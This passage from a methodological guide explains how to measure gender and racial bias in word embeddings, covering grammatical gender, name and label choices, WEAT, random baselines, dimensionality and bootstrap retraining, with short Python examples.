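Bolukbasi and colleagues removed words with capital letters, while Zhang and colleagues kept them. This is the main reason Zhang and colleagues ended up with almost twice as many words from the same 50,000 entries. In English, removing capitalised words excludes people's names, places, nationalities and religions, which is a serious loss in a study of ethnic or religious bias.

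The Google News file also has separate vectors for *professor*, *professors*, *Professor* and *PROFESSOR*. Zhang and colleagues compared such forms for 230 occupations. Agreement with the basic form (kappa), averaged over the ten base pairs, was 0.58 for an initial capital, 0.46 for the plural and 0.29 for all capitals. This is why *surgeon* can be closer to one word of a base pair and *surgeons* closer to the other. Capitalising the base words also changes the results. The kappa between *she*–*he* and *She*–*He* was 0.65, but between *gal*–*guy* and *Gal*–*Guy* it was only 0.03.

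Researchers who train their own vectors can convert the text to lower case first. This gives the model more examples of each word, but it also merges the month *May* with the verb *may*, and the surname *Baker* with the occupation.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, a female nurse is an *enfermera* and a male nurse is an *enfermero*. These words fall on the female and male sides of a gender direction, as they should, so their positions don't measure stereotypes. Nouns for objects also have a gender, and the articles and adjectives around them change to match. The word for "moon" is feminine in Spanish and masculine in German, while the word for "sun" is the reverse.

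An embedding is learned from neighbouring words, so these articles and adjectives affect the vectors. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) found that nouns for objects were closer to other nouns of the same grammatical gender.

Grammatical gender can have a larger effect than the social bias being measured. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained vectors on film subtitles in four languages and applied the Word Embedding Association Test, whose effect size cannot exceed 2. The association of career words with men and family words with women had an effect size of 1.6 in English. In German it was 0.85 and not statistically significant. The association of masculine nouns with men and feminine nouns with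 women was 1.9 in both German and Spanish. When they compared only masculine nouns, the career–family difference disappeared.

Reducing every word to its base form before training removed most of the grammatical effect, but it can also remove the words under study. In English and Dutch, the procedure turned *she* into *he*, which made a *she*–*he* ranking impossible with the resulting vectors. Gonen and colleagues instead neutralised the gender signals in the surrounding words, which worked but required careful use of grammar software for each language.

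Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, kept the vectors and separated two directions within them:

1. Compute a gender direction from pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* (woman and man).
2. Find the direction that best separates about 3,000 feminine nouns from about 3,000 masculine ones. This is the grammatical direction.
3. Subtract from the gender direction the part that lies along the grammatical one. The cosine between the two was 0.389, so they overlapped but were far from identical.

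On the corrected direction, Spanish words for objects such as maps and spoons scored close to zero. The researchers then compared the two forms of each occupation and found that the feminine forms were further from zero. This may reflect a view of men as the normal holders of these jobs, but Spanish speakers also use masculine forms for mixed groups, which would pull those forms towards zero even without any stereotype about the occupation.

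Xiao and Li (2026) extended the method to contextual models in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, using about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for objects. Subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one, or the reverse, was the simplest way to find the grammatical direction and worked best. Removing the direction found this way reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns by 93%, compared with 44% for the method that Zhou and colleagues had used in step 2. It also preserved 82% of the gap between masculine and feminine forms of occupations.

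Xiao and Li recommend placing the nouns in short, neutral template sentences instead of sentences from Wikipedia. The templates removed slightly more of the grammatical gap. But on the combined score, which also counts how well the occupations keep their gender, Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six combinations of language and model.

*Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) compares the list of job titles that a model returns for a masculine title with the list for its feminine form, without using a gender direction. If gender did not affect the matching, the two lists would be the same. Every model tested returned different lists, and the differences in performance were usually largest in German.

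Translating an English word list does not solve the problem. In *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*, the similarity of the Italian words to *lei* (she) and *lui* (he) depended heavily on the gender the translation program gave them. *Lei* is also the polite Italian word for "you", so the Italian base pair has an ambiguity that *she* and *he* do not.

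Dutch is a borderline case. McCurdy and Serbetçi grouped it with English because its two noun classes do not correspond to masculine and feminine. *Is She Even Relevant?* warns that Dutch still marks gender in the form of some words, and that this probably complicates measurement there too.

### Finding skewed words without a preset list

A researcher can also use the vectors to choose which words to examine. Chaloner and Maldonado first sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar words, then listed the most male and most female words in each cluster. In a Google News cluster about food, the male list included *juicy steaks* and *beef patty topped*, and the female list included *cakes cupcakes* and *champagne truffles*. Other clusters contained little except the names of male and female basketball players.

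Every cluster the researchers tested was statistically significant, with p below 0.001, but the way they sorted the words guaranteed this result. The test measures how often a random division of the chosen words gives a larger gap than the observed one. No division could give a larger gap, because they had put the highest-scoring words in one list and the lowest-scoring in the other.

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, avoided this problem, and did not specify the groups in advance either:

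1. Take first names from United States birth records and remove those with another common meaning, such as *May* and *Virginia*.
2. Sort the names into 12 clusters by their vectors.
3. Sort the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 topics.
4. For each topic and cluster of names, pick the three words most associated with those names.
5. Rotate all the name vectors together in a random direction, pick the words again, and repeat this 10,000 times.

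The rotation keeps the names' similarities to each other but breaks their connection with the other words. The program picks the most extreme words again after each rotation, so the comparison accounts for this selection. The researchers also corrected for the large number of tests.

They found 235 significant associations in the Google News vectors. They then showed crowd workers the words from the 12 strongest topics and asked which group of names each set of words would stereotypically go with. The workers' most common choice matched the program's in 72% of cases. Across the three embeddings in the study, the workers chose between about eight groups on average, so guessing would have been right about one time in eight. The program found 442 associations in the GloVe vectors, but the workers' most common choice matched the program's in only 48% of cases.

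The clusters included a group of Israeli names that the researchers say they might not have thought to test. But the method can find only groups whose names have distinct vectors, and names differ by age, religion and ethnicity as well as gender. It also does not distinguish stereotypes from definitions. For example, one set of words for a mostly female group was *registered nurse*, *homemaker* and *chairwoman*.

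### Reporting results over several pairs

Antoniak and Mimno recommend publishing every word list with the reasons for choosing it, and comparing the results with those from alternative lists. For a ranking, this means choosing the base pairs before looking at the scores and reporting every pair. The following code continues the earlier program for *she* minus *he*. It leaves out *Mary* and *John* because that program kept only lower-case words.

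```python
pairs = [("she", "he"), ("her", "his"), ("woman", "man"),
         ("herself", "himself"), ("daughter", "son"),
         ("mother", "father"), ("gal", "guy"),
         ("girl", "boy"), ("female", "male")]

D = np.array([M[words.index(a)] - M[words.index(b)] for a, b in pairs])
D = D / np.linalg.norm(D, axis=1, keepdims=True)
S = M @ D.T                      # one column of scores per pair

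for w in ["nurse", "surgeon", "professor"]:
    s = S[words.index(w)]
    print(w, "mean", s.mean(), "lowest", s.min(),
          "highest", s.max(), "female side:", (s > 0).sum(), "of 9")
```

Sorting words by their mean score gives the same order as ranking them against the average of the nine scaled difference vectors, so only one is needed. A word's lowest and highest scores show how much its result depends on the pair. Under RIPA, for example, *surgeon* is on the male side with *she*–*he* and on the female side with *woman*–*man*, so it has no consistent direction.

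Agreement among all nine pairs is good evidence that a score does not come from one word's odd meanings. The pairs are not independent, though, because *she*, *her* and *herself* appear in many of the same sentences.

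## Racial and ethnic terms

Race is harder to measure by subtraction than gender because English has no racial counterpart to *she* and *he*, two common pronouns with few other meanings. *Black* and *white* are the obvious pair, but they are also colours and surnames, so their difference vector also reflects their use in describing clothes, wine and chess pieces.

Labels also go in and out of use. During the twentieth century, American writers moved from *colored* and *Negro* to *black* and *African American*. In an embedding trained on text from several decades, an older label's associations reflect both the period when it was common and the group it names.

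Writers often leave the majority group unnamed. Where most lawyers are white, a reporter is more likely to mention a lawyer's race if the lawyer is Black, just as writers say *male nurse* more often than *female nurse*. *White* therefore describes people mainly in text about race, such as articles on segregation, so its vector is a poor guide to how reporters write about white people in general.

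The vectors contain racial information. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) found that a race direction accounted for 0.48% of the variation in the Google News vectors, and a gender direction for 0.57%. Because the vectors have 300 dimensions, an average direction would account for 0.33%.

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, compared twelve public embeddings with a survey about 57 kinds of people, such as doctors and bullies. The embeddings matched the respondents' beliefs about gender much better than their beliefs about race. Much of this gap is due to the choice of words. The survey included a dozen words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *boy*, but only five racial or ethnic labels, so the answers varied more on gender. Joseph and Morgan say that a list of heavily racialised words might reverse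 the result. The embeddings' racial scores were accurate for *criminal*, the word that respondents most associated with Black people, but not for *liberal*.

Without a pair like *she* and *he*, researchers use group labels, first names or surnames to represent each group.

### Group labels

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations in the Google News vectors along the vector *minorities* minus *whites*. The occupations closest to *whites* were *parliamentarian*, *advocate*, *deputy*, *chancellor*, *legislator* and *lawyer*. Those closest to *minorities* were *butler*, *footballer*, *socialite* and *crooner*. The researchers called this a strong racial stereotype, but they gave no scores and did not check the ranking with crowd workers, as they had for gender.

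News articles use *minorities* for religious, linguistic and sexual minorities as well as racial ones. Many of these people are white, such as Hungarian speakers in Romania, so *minorities* is not the opposite of *whites*. The word also combines groups with very different stereotypes into one vector, so the ranking cannot show which group, if any, the vectors associate with butlers.

The political occupations at the *whites* end are surprising, because *minorities* is a common word in writing about law and policy. Publishing each occupation's cosine with both base words would show whether *legislator* is close to *whites* or just further from *minorities*. Repeating the ranking with *blacks* minus *whites* would show how much the ranking depends on the word *minorities*.

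More specific labels have other problems. According to the review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the nearest word to *black_male* in the Google News vectors was *assaulted*, and the nearest phrase to *white_male* was *entitled_to*. *Black male* is common in police descriptions of suspects, so its vector probably reflects crime reports more than other writing about Black men. The result is evidence about how newspapers use the phrase, and perhaps about whose race they mention in crime reports.

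### The analogy about *black* and *criminal*

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. Nissim and colleagues discovered, and confirmed with the researchers, that the title reverses the analogy the vectors produced. Manzini and colleagues had meant to ask "*black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to what?" but accidentally asked "*caucasian* is to *criminal* as *black* is to what?" and found *police* among the answers.

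The mistake was easy to miss because an analogy query mostly returns words similar to the start word. *Police* is similar to *criminal*, so the query can return it whichever group comes first.

Manzini and colleagues corrected the queries in a second version of the paper and replaced the examples in a third, but kept the title. Nissim and colleagues then ran the new queries on the same five embeddings, which differed only in their random starting numbers. They used 3CosAdd, the standard scoring rule, allowed the input words as answers, and averaged the position of each published answer. These are some of the results:

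| Version | Published analogy | Average position of the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Second | *caucasian* is to *lawful* as *black* is to *criminal* | 2.0 |
| Second | *black* is to *killer* as *asian* is to *engineer* | 5.2 |
| Third | *asian* is to *laborer* as *black* is to *landowner* | 3.0 |
| Third | *black* is to *homeless* as *caucasian* is to *servicemen* | 211.6 |
| Third | *christian* is to *familial* as *muslim* is to *warzone* | 7,172 |

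In the first example, *criminal* ranked highest after the start word, *lawful*. This is weak evidence of racial bias because the next words, *defamation*, *libel* and *vigilante*, also relate to the law. Similarity to *lawful* could therefore explain most of the list.

The examples in the third version are worse. Thousands of words fitted the last query better than *warzone*. The paper does not make clear which scoring rule produced its examples, so Nissim and colleagues tried three. With each rule, four of the six analogies did not appear even among the top ten answers. Readers who see only the published word cannot know that the researchers passed over hundreds of others to reach it.

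### Comparing more than two groups

The paper's main contribution, a method of debiasing for more than two groups, does not depend on the analogies. The method takes the vectors for a set of labels, such as *black*, *caucasian* and *asian*, and subtracts their average from each one. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation among them, and removes those directions from the vectors of words that should be neutral.

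These directions are unsuitable for ranking words because a line has only two ends, which is enough for female and male but not for three groups. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify the most extreme words for each group.

An appendix to the paper contains a better method for rankings, which compares each group with the average of all the groups. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the three label vectors, scaled to length 1, and μ their average. For a word *w*, the first group's score, before division by the length of *a* − μ, is

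*w* · (*a* − μ) = cos(*w*, *a*) − [cos(*w*, *a*) + cos(*w*, *b*) + cos(*w*, *c*)] / 3

If the cosines are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, their average is 0.20, and subtracting it gives scores of 0.10, −0.02 and −0.08. The scores always add up to zero. Adding a fourth group changes the average and therefore every score, so a researcher has to state which groups were compared.

The paper measures how well debiasing works by the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between group labels and stereotyped words. For race, the average rose from 0.892 to 0.925 with one form of debiasing and to 0.985 with another. But this average cannot show a difference between groups. For example, the average distance is 0.9 whether *criminal* has a cosine of 0.3 with one label and 0 with two others, or 0.1 with all three.

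### First names

Names avoid the confusion with colours, and writers use them whether or not race is the subject. Caliskan and colleagues compared European American names, such as *Brad* and *Emily*, with African American names, such as *Darnell* and *Lakisha*. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In all three tests, the European American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words:

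| Source of the names | Names per group | Pleasant and unpleasant words | Effect size, GloVe | Effect size, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Association Test, 1998 | 32 | 25 of each | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Résumé experiment, 2004 | 16 (word2vec: 18) | 25 of each | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Résumé experiment, 2004 | 16 (word2vec: 18) | 8 of each | 1.28 | 0.72 |

All six results were statistically significant. In the résumé experiment, economists had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer.

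The longer list of unpleasant words includes *jail* and *poverty*, which may reflect real inequalities. The shorter list has neither word and consists mostly of general terms such as *agony*, *terrible* and *awful*. The effect was smaller with the shorter list but still large, so *jail* and *poverty* cannot explain all of it.

Rare names are a problem for the method. The 1998 study had 50 names for each group, but 18 of the African American ones were too rare in GloVe's training text. The researchers testing GloVe dropped them, along with 18 randomly chosen European American names.

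WEAT measures only the difference between the groups, so a large effect size does not mean that the African American names are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. When *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the comparison with longer word lists from a psychological dictionary, both sets of names were closer to the positive words than to the negative ones.

A name also "rarely points to one clean attribute" (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). Swinger and colleagues, for example, found clusters of first names in the Google News vectors. The cluster with the highest proportion of Black people, which included *Latisha* and *Takiyah*, was 48% Black and 47% white. It was also 89% female, with an average birth year of 1978. Other clusters had average birth years as far apart as 1968 and 1993. A difference between two lists of names can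 therefore come from age or gender as well as race.

People do not always recognise the groups either. Before the main experiment, Swinger and colleagues asked crowd workers to match names with the 12 clusters, and only 37% got more than half right.

People in the news are not typical of everyone who shares their names. For a mostly male cluster of names, 32% Black and including *Demetrius* and *Davonta*, the program picked *cornerback*, *tailback* and *wide receiver* from the sports words and *aggravated robbery* from the crime words. Crowd workers agreed that the crime words matched a stereotype about this group. The football positions may simply reflect the names of professional players.

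Race and gender also interact. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* scored personality traits on a race scale and a gender scale, then sorted them into four groups. White men received 59% of the traits and Black women 5%. The paper interprets this as a sign that English-language text overlooks Black women. The percentages also depend on where the zero point lies on each scale.

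### Whether the name tests measure attitudes

If the name tests measure prejudice, places with more prejudiced residents should have stronger negative associations with Black names. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested this with 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States:

1. Train word2vec on a million tweets, with the same number from each area.
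2. Continue training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its own tweets.
3. Run WEAT on each copy, using the names and words from Caliskan and colleagues.
4. Repeat the process five times and average the results.
5. Compare each area's result with surveys, Implicit Association Test scores and residential segregation.

The table shows how strongly the WEAT results were related to each measure, before and after controlling for one other variable, on the same scale as a correlation.

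| Measure | No controls | Controlling for the Black share of the population | Controlling for the frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported bias | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Every relationship in the first column is statistically significant, but three of the five are in the opposite direction from the one expected. For example, tweets from areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment had weaker negative associations with Black names. None of the relationships was significant after van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often the Black names appeared relative to all the names in the test.

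They attribute the results to word frequency. Positive words are more common than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words, even if nobody writes anything negative about the people who have it. Black names are rare on Twitter in areas with few Black residents, so WEAT scores indicate more bias there.

The evidence is strong for the survey measures, especially because prejudice cannot easily explain the results that were opposite to the expected direction. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 with either control. The study also compares regions, so it does not prove that frequency explains the results Caliskan and colleagues found in GloVe. But anyone who reports such a result now has to rule out frequency.

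Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) found another reason for caution in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. In many embeddings the vectors point partly in the same direction, so even unrelated words have a positive cosine. In the GloVe file they used, which was smaller than the one in the 2016 tests, two random words had an average cosine of 0.19. They corrected this by "whitening", which subtracts the average vector from each vector and rescales the results so that they vary equally in every direction.

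After whitening, the effect size for the 1998 names fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe and was no longer significant. The effects for the résumé names also shrank but remained significant in both GloVe and word2vec. The association of male names with careers and female names with family hardly changed in GloVe, falling from 1.72 to 1.63. Across seven static and contextual models, 12 results lost significance, 8 of them about race.

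Ono and colleagues do not know why race is affected most. Whitening also made the similarities between GloVe vectors match human ratings more closely on all three standard tests, which is a good reason to trust the corrected scores. For word2vec, whitening improved the match on one test and slightly worsened it on the other two, so neither the original nor the whitened vectors are clearly better.

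### Surnames

Surnames can identify groups that first names do not. Swinger and colleagues found no mainly Asian American cluster among first names, probably because many Asian Americans have first names that are common among other Americans. When they used surnames instead, they found a largely Asian cluster that included *Yu*, *Feng* and *Nakamura*. Garg and colleagues also used surnames to represent ethnic groups in twentieth-century text.

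A surname does not show where someone lives. In international news, *Yu* often refers to people in China, so a score meant to measure bias toward Asian Americans also includes associations with Chinese politics and business. Surnames are also of little use for comparing Black and white Americans, who share many of them. Some surnames, such as *Baker* and *Young*, are ordinary words.

Census data can help researchers choose names. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), the 2020 census files cover 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names. The paper also cites evidence that errors in guessing race from names vary with income. A list of the most recognisable names may therefore over-represent richer or poorer members of a group.

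### Requirements for a defensible ranking

A researcher should choose the names from population data before looking at the vectors. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) instead selected names whose vectors were much closer to one group than to any other. This suited its test of how language models respond to names in short biographies. In a ranking, this method would be circular because it would measure the same associations used to select the names.

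The name lists for different groups should match in gender, typical birth year and frequency in the training text. A ranking also needs neutral words for comparison, because the score for *criminal* is weak evidence of bias if *table* and *Tuesday* score as high. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that many studies leave out neutral words.

Labels and names should have separate rankings. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed language models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. The direction of the bias could also depend on the cue. If a word ranks near the top with names but not with labels, the researcher has learned about the names but not yet about the group. Skin-toned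 emojis, which *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) tested with WEAT, are another possible cue for recent text, but older text has none.

This code continues the earlier program and ranks words for three groups by comparing each group with the average of all three. Four names per group are enough to show the method but too few for a real study.

```python
groups = {
    "African American": ["Darnell", "Jermaine", "Lakisha", "Tanisha"],
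    "European American": ["Brett", "Neil", "Emily", "Jill"],
    "Hispanic": ["Miguel", "Emilio", "Violeta", "Yareli"],
}

C = np.array([np.mean([vectors.get_vector(n, norm=True) for n in names], axis=0)
              for names in groups.values()])
C = C - C.mean(axis=0)                            # subtract the average group
C = C / np.linalg.norm(C, axis=1, keepdims=True)
S = M @ C.T                                       # one column per group

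for j, (group, names) in enumerate(groups.items()):
    top = np.argsort(-S[:, j])[:20]
    print(group, [words[i] for i in top])
    print("frequency ranks:", [vectors.key_to_index[n] for n in names])
```

The last line prints each name's position in the Google News file, which lists words roughly from most to least frequent. If one group's names appear much further down than another's, the researcher should replace them with names of similar frequency before interpreting the ranking.

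Directly counting the words near the names also helps. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), which studies race and gender in Caribbean newspapers from 1770 to 1870, uses pointwise mutual information alongside WEAT. Reading the sentences where the words occur together shows whether *robbery* appears near a name because the person was a suspect, a victim or the reporter who wrote the article.

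## Testing a ranking against chance, word frequency and retraining

If a researcher subtracts the vector for *table* from the vector for *Tuesday* and ranks occupations along the resulting direction, some occupations will come first even though the direction is meaningless. So it matters how high scores get by chance, and whether the same words would come first in retrained vectors.

### Scores along a random direction

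If word vectors point equally in all directions, the cosine between a word's vector and a random direction averages zero, and its typical size depends only on the number of dimensions. The axes can be rotated so that the random direction is the first axis, which makes the cosine the first coordinate of the word's unit vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, so with 300 dimensions each square averages 1/300, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√300, or 0.058. The average distance from zero is about 0.8 times as large, or 0.046.

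Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the words for 327 occupations were an average of 0.08 from zero along the gender direction. Along a random direction, the average would be more than half as large.

By the same calculation, the highest score among 327 unrelated words along a random direction would be about 0.17, and the twelfth highest about 0.10. All the known scores in the *she* list of occupations are far above these, from *homemaker* at 0.36 to *stylist* at 0.25. The *he* list is much closer to chance, from *maestro* in first place at −0.20 to *boss* in twelfth at −0.09. In a vocabulary of 26,377 words, even the tenth highest random score would be about 0.19.

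### A comparison with random word pairs

Real vectors are spread unevenly, so two random words in the Google News vectors have an average cosine of 0.13 rather than zero. Occupations also resemble each other, because they all describe people at work, so a direction that happens to point towards such words raises all their scores together. The average distance of the 327 occupations' scores from zero can therefore vary much more by chance than it would if the occupations were independent. If they were, chance would rarely push that average above 0.05, and 0.08 would be decisive.

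A better standard is how random pairs of words score in the same embedding. The researcher replaces *she* and *he* with each random pair, recomputes the scores, and counts how often a random pair does at least as well. The random words should be about as frequent as *she* and *he*, because cosines depend on frequency. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) compared the cosines of 500 random pairs for each combination of word frequencies and found that the average was highest when both words were frequent.

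This code continues the earlier program:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
jobs = [words.index(w) for w in
        ["nurse", "surgeon", "teacher", "lawyer", "carpenter",
         "librarian", "engineer", "accountant", "journalist", "chef"]]
gendered = {"she", "he", "her", "his", "him",
            "woman", "man", "women", "men"}

def similar_rank(word):              # from half to twice the word's rank
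    r = words.index(word)
    while True:
        k = rng.integers(r // 2, 2 * r + 1)
        if words[k] not in gendered:
            return k

real = np.abs(scores[jobs]).mean()
chance = []
while len(chance) < 1000:
    i, j = similar_rank("she"), similar_rank("he")
    if i != j:
        v = M[i] - M[j]
        chance.append(np.abs(M[jobs] @ v).mean() / np.linalg.norm(v))

print("she-he:", real, "random pairs:", np.mean(chance))
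print("share at least as high:", np.mean(np.array(chance) >= real))
```

Ten occupations are enough to show the method, but a real study needs a full list. The researcher must choose that list before seeing the ranking, because occupations picked from the extremes of the ranking would beat random pairs whatever direction was tested. A stricter version of the test uses only random pairs whose words are about as similar to each other as *she* and *he*.

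### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known significance test in this field is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from Caliskan and colleagues. It scores each target word by how much closer it is to one set of attribute words than to the other, and the effect size is the gap between the two target sets' average scores, in standard deviations. To get a p-value, the test reshuffles the target words:

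1. Add up the scores in the first target set and subtract the scores in the second.
2. Pool the target words and split them into two equal sets in every possible way.
3. Repeat the subtraction for each split.
4. Count the share of splits that give a larger result than the original one. This share is the p-value.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* gives an example in which *he* scores 0.5 and *man* 0.3, while *she* scores −0.3 and *woman* −0.6. The averages are 0.4 and −0.45, the standard deviation is 0.44, and the effect size is about 1.9. The p-value is 0 because none of the six ways to split four words into two pairs gives a larger result. This is weak evidence, since an arbitrary split would rank first one time in six. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits.

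These are the results for GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl, apart from the racial comparisons. The last column gives the effect size that psychologists found when they gave people the Implicit Association Test.

| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target set | Effect size, GloVe | p-value, GloVe | Effect size, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.35 |
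| instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.66 |
| male names, female names | career, family | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| mathematics, arts | male, female | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| science, arts | male, female | 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.47 |
| mental diseases, physical diseases | temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.01 |
| young people's names, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | 1.42 |

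WEAT effect sizes are not comparable with those from psychology studies, as Caliskan and colleagues point out, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With eight words per set, random splits of the target words give effect sizes with a standard deviation of about 0.52, so a "medium" effect is well within the range expected by chance. With 25 words per set, the standard deviation is about 0.29.

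A low p-value means that an arbitrary division of these target words would rarely produce such a large gap. It doesn't show how much the gap would change with different words, a different text or a retrained model. The test also treats each word as separate evidence, although *algebra*, *geometry* and *calculus* have similar vectors and partly repeat each other. The gap may still come from something other than social bias, such as a difference in word frequency.

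### Averages that hide the spread

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* argues that WEAT creates false confidence because it averages the cosines before testing them. The researchers simulated cosines for two sets of eight target words with no bias, and picked out a sample with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. In the individual cosines, the gap between the two sets of target words was small, somewhere between 0.005 and 0.061 for one set of attributes and not clearly different from zero for the other.

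The example shows that a large effect size can come from a tiny difference in cosines, because WEAT divides by the spread of the averages, not of the individual cosines. It does not show that WEAT often gives false positives, because the sample was chosen for being unusual. Any sound test gives p below 0.05 for one unbiased sample in twenty.

Their alternative is a statistical model that estimates, with a margin of uncertainty, how close each group word is to four kinds of attribute: stereotypes of its own group, stereotypes of other groups, neutral words about people, and other neutral words. The margins were wide. In both the Google News and GloVe vectors, gendered words were about as close to the other gender's stereotypes as to their own. The results for race and religion were similar.

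This is a useful warning about short word lists, but the model is also not very sensitive to gender associations, because it compares the distance from *she* to *nurse* with the distance from *she* to *manager*, and these differ for many reasons besides gender. A difference score compares the distances from *she* and *he* to the same word, which cancels much of that variation.

### The number of dimensions

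The chance level depends on the length of the vectors, so the same score means different things in different embeddings. These figures follow from the formula 1/√*n*:

| Numbers per vector | Standard deviation of random cosines | Average distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.046 |

An average of 0.08 is above chance with 300 numbers and exactly at chance with 100.

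Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, found the same decline in real vectors. They trained skip-gram on 23,000 Wikipedia articles several times, changing only the number of dimensions. Occupations moved closer to zero on the gender direction as dimensions were added. Cosines between random words shrank too, so they attribute the decline to geometry and warn against reading it as a reduction in bias. The order of the occupations was unstable with few dimensions but fairly steady from 128 upwards.

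In the published GloVe files, the number of dimensions in the vectors affected the average more than the choice of text did. Whether Twitter or Wikipedia looked more biased also depended on the number of dimensions. Comparisons between texts therefore need vectors with the same number of dimensions, trained with the same settings.

Mirzaev and colleagues also resampled the lists of gendered and neutral words, drawing words at random with repeats allowed. In vectors trained on Reddit forums, the politics forum had a higher average score than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation from resampling (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum, and that difference was too large to attribute to resampling (p < 0.001).

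### Training the vectors again

Word2vec and GloVe both start from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. The text is also a sample. A newspaper could easily have printed a few different articles, and an archive could have lost some. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured both kinds of variation with six small collections, from 3,666 music articles in the *New York Times* to 331,635 posts on a Reddit science forum. For each collection and each of four training methods, they trained 50 embeddings in each of three ways:

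- with the same documents in the same order, so that only the algorithm's own randomness varied
- with the documents in a random order
- with a bootstrap sample, which draws as many documents as the collection contains but puts each one back after drawing it. Some documents then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.

Changing the order made little difference. Bootstrap sampling made the cosines vary more with all four methods, and the lists of nearest neighbours changed with them. These are the five nearest neighbours of *pregnancy* in three skip-gram embeddings, each trained on a bootstrap sample of 9,729 opinions from a United States appeals court:

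| Rank | Run 1 | Run 5 | Run 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *viability* | *trimester* | *abdomen* |
| 2 | *pregnancies* | *surgery* | *tenure* |
| 3 | *abortion* | *incarceration* | *stepfather* |
| 4 | *abortions* | *visit* | *wife* |
| 5 | *fetus* | *arrival* | *groin* |

The top ten lists from runs 1 and 7 share no words. A researcher who trained only once might have written about judges and abortion, or about judges and prison visits, depending on the run. GloVe vectors trained on the much larger science forum varied less between runs. *Selection* was the nearest neighbour of *evolution* in all seven runs shown in the paper, although *human* and *humans* were near the top in one run and missing from the top ten in another.

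Variation was greater in smaller collections. It was also greater when Antoniak and Mimno sampled whole documents instead of sentences, because a word such as a defendant's name may occur many times in one document and nowhere else. They recommend averaging cosines over many bootstrap samples and found that about 20 were enough.

The same procedure works for a ranking by difference score:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the documents.
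2. Train an embedding on it with a new random seed.
3. Compute every word's difference score.
4. Repeat 20 times, then report each word's average score, its lowest and highest scores, and how often it reached the top 50.

The embeddings do not need aligning, because each score compares vectors from a single run. But the procedure requires the original text, so nobody can apply it to the Google News vectors with only the downloaded file. The results for *pregnancy* also come from a collection thousands of times smaller than the 100 billion words used to train those vectors, and losing one document would matter far less in the larger collection.

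Retraining is still uncommon. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) notes that the vast majority of applications ignore uncertainty in the vectors, even those that use small bodies of text. It introduces GloVe-V, which estimates the uncertainty of GloVe vectors from the co-occurrence data. Words with less data should have less certain positions.

### Removing a few documents

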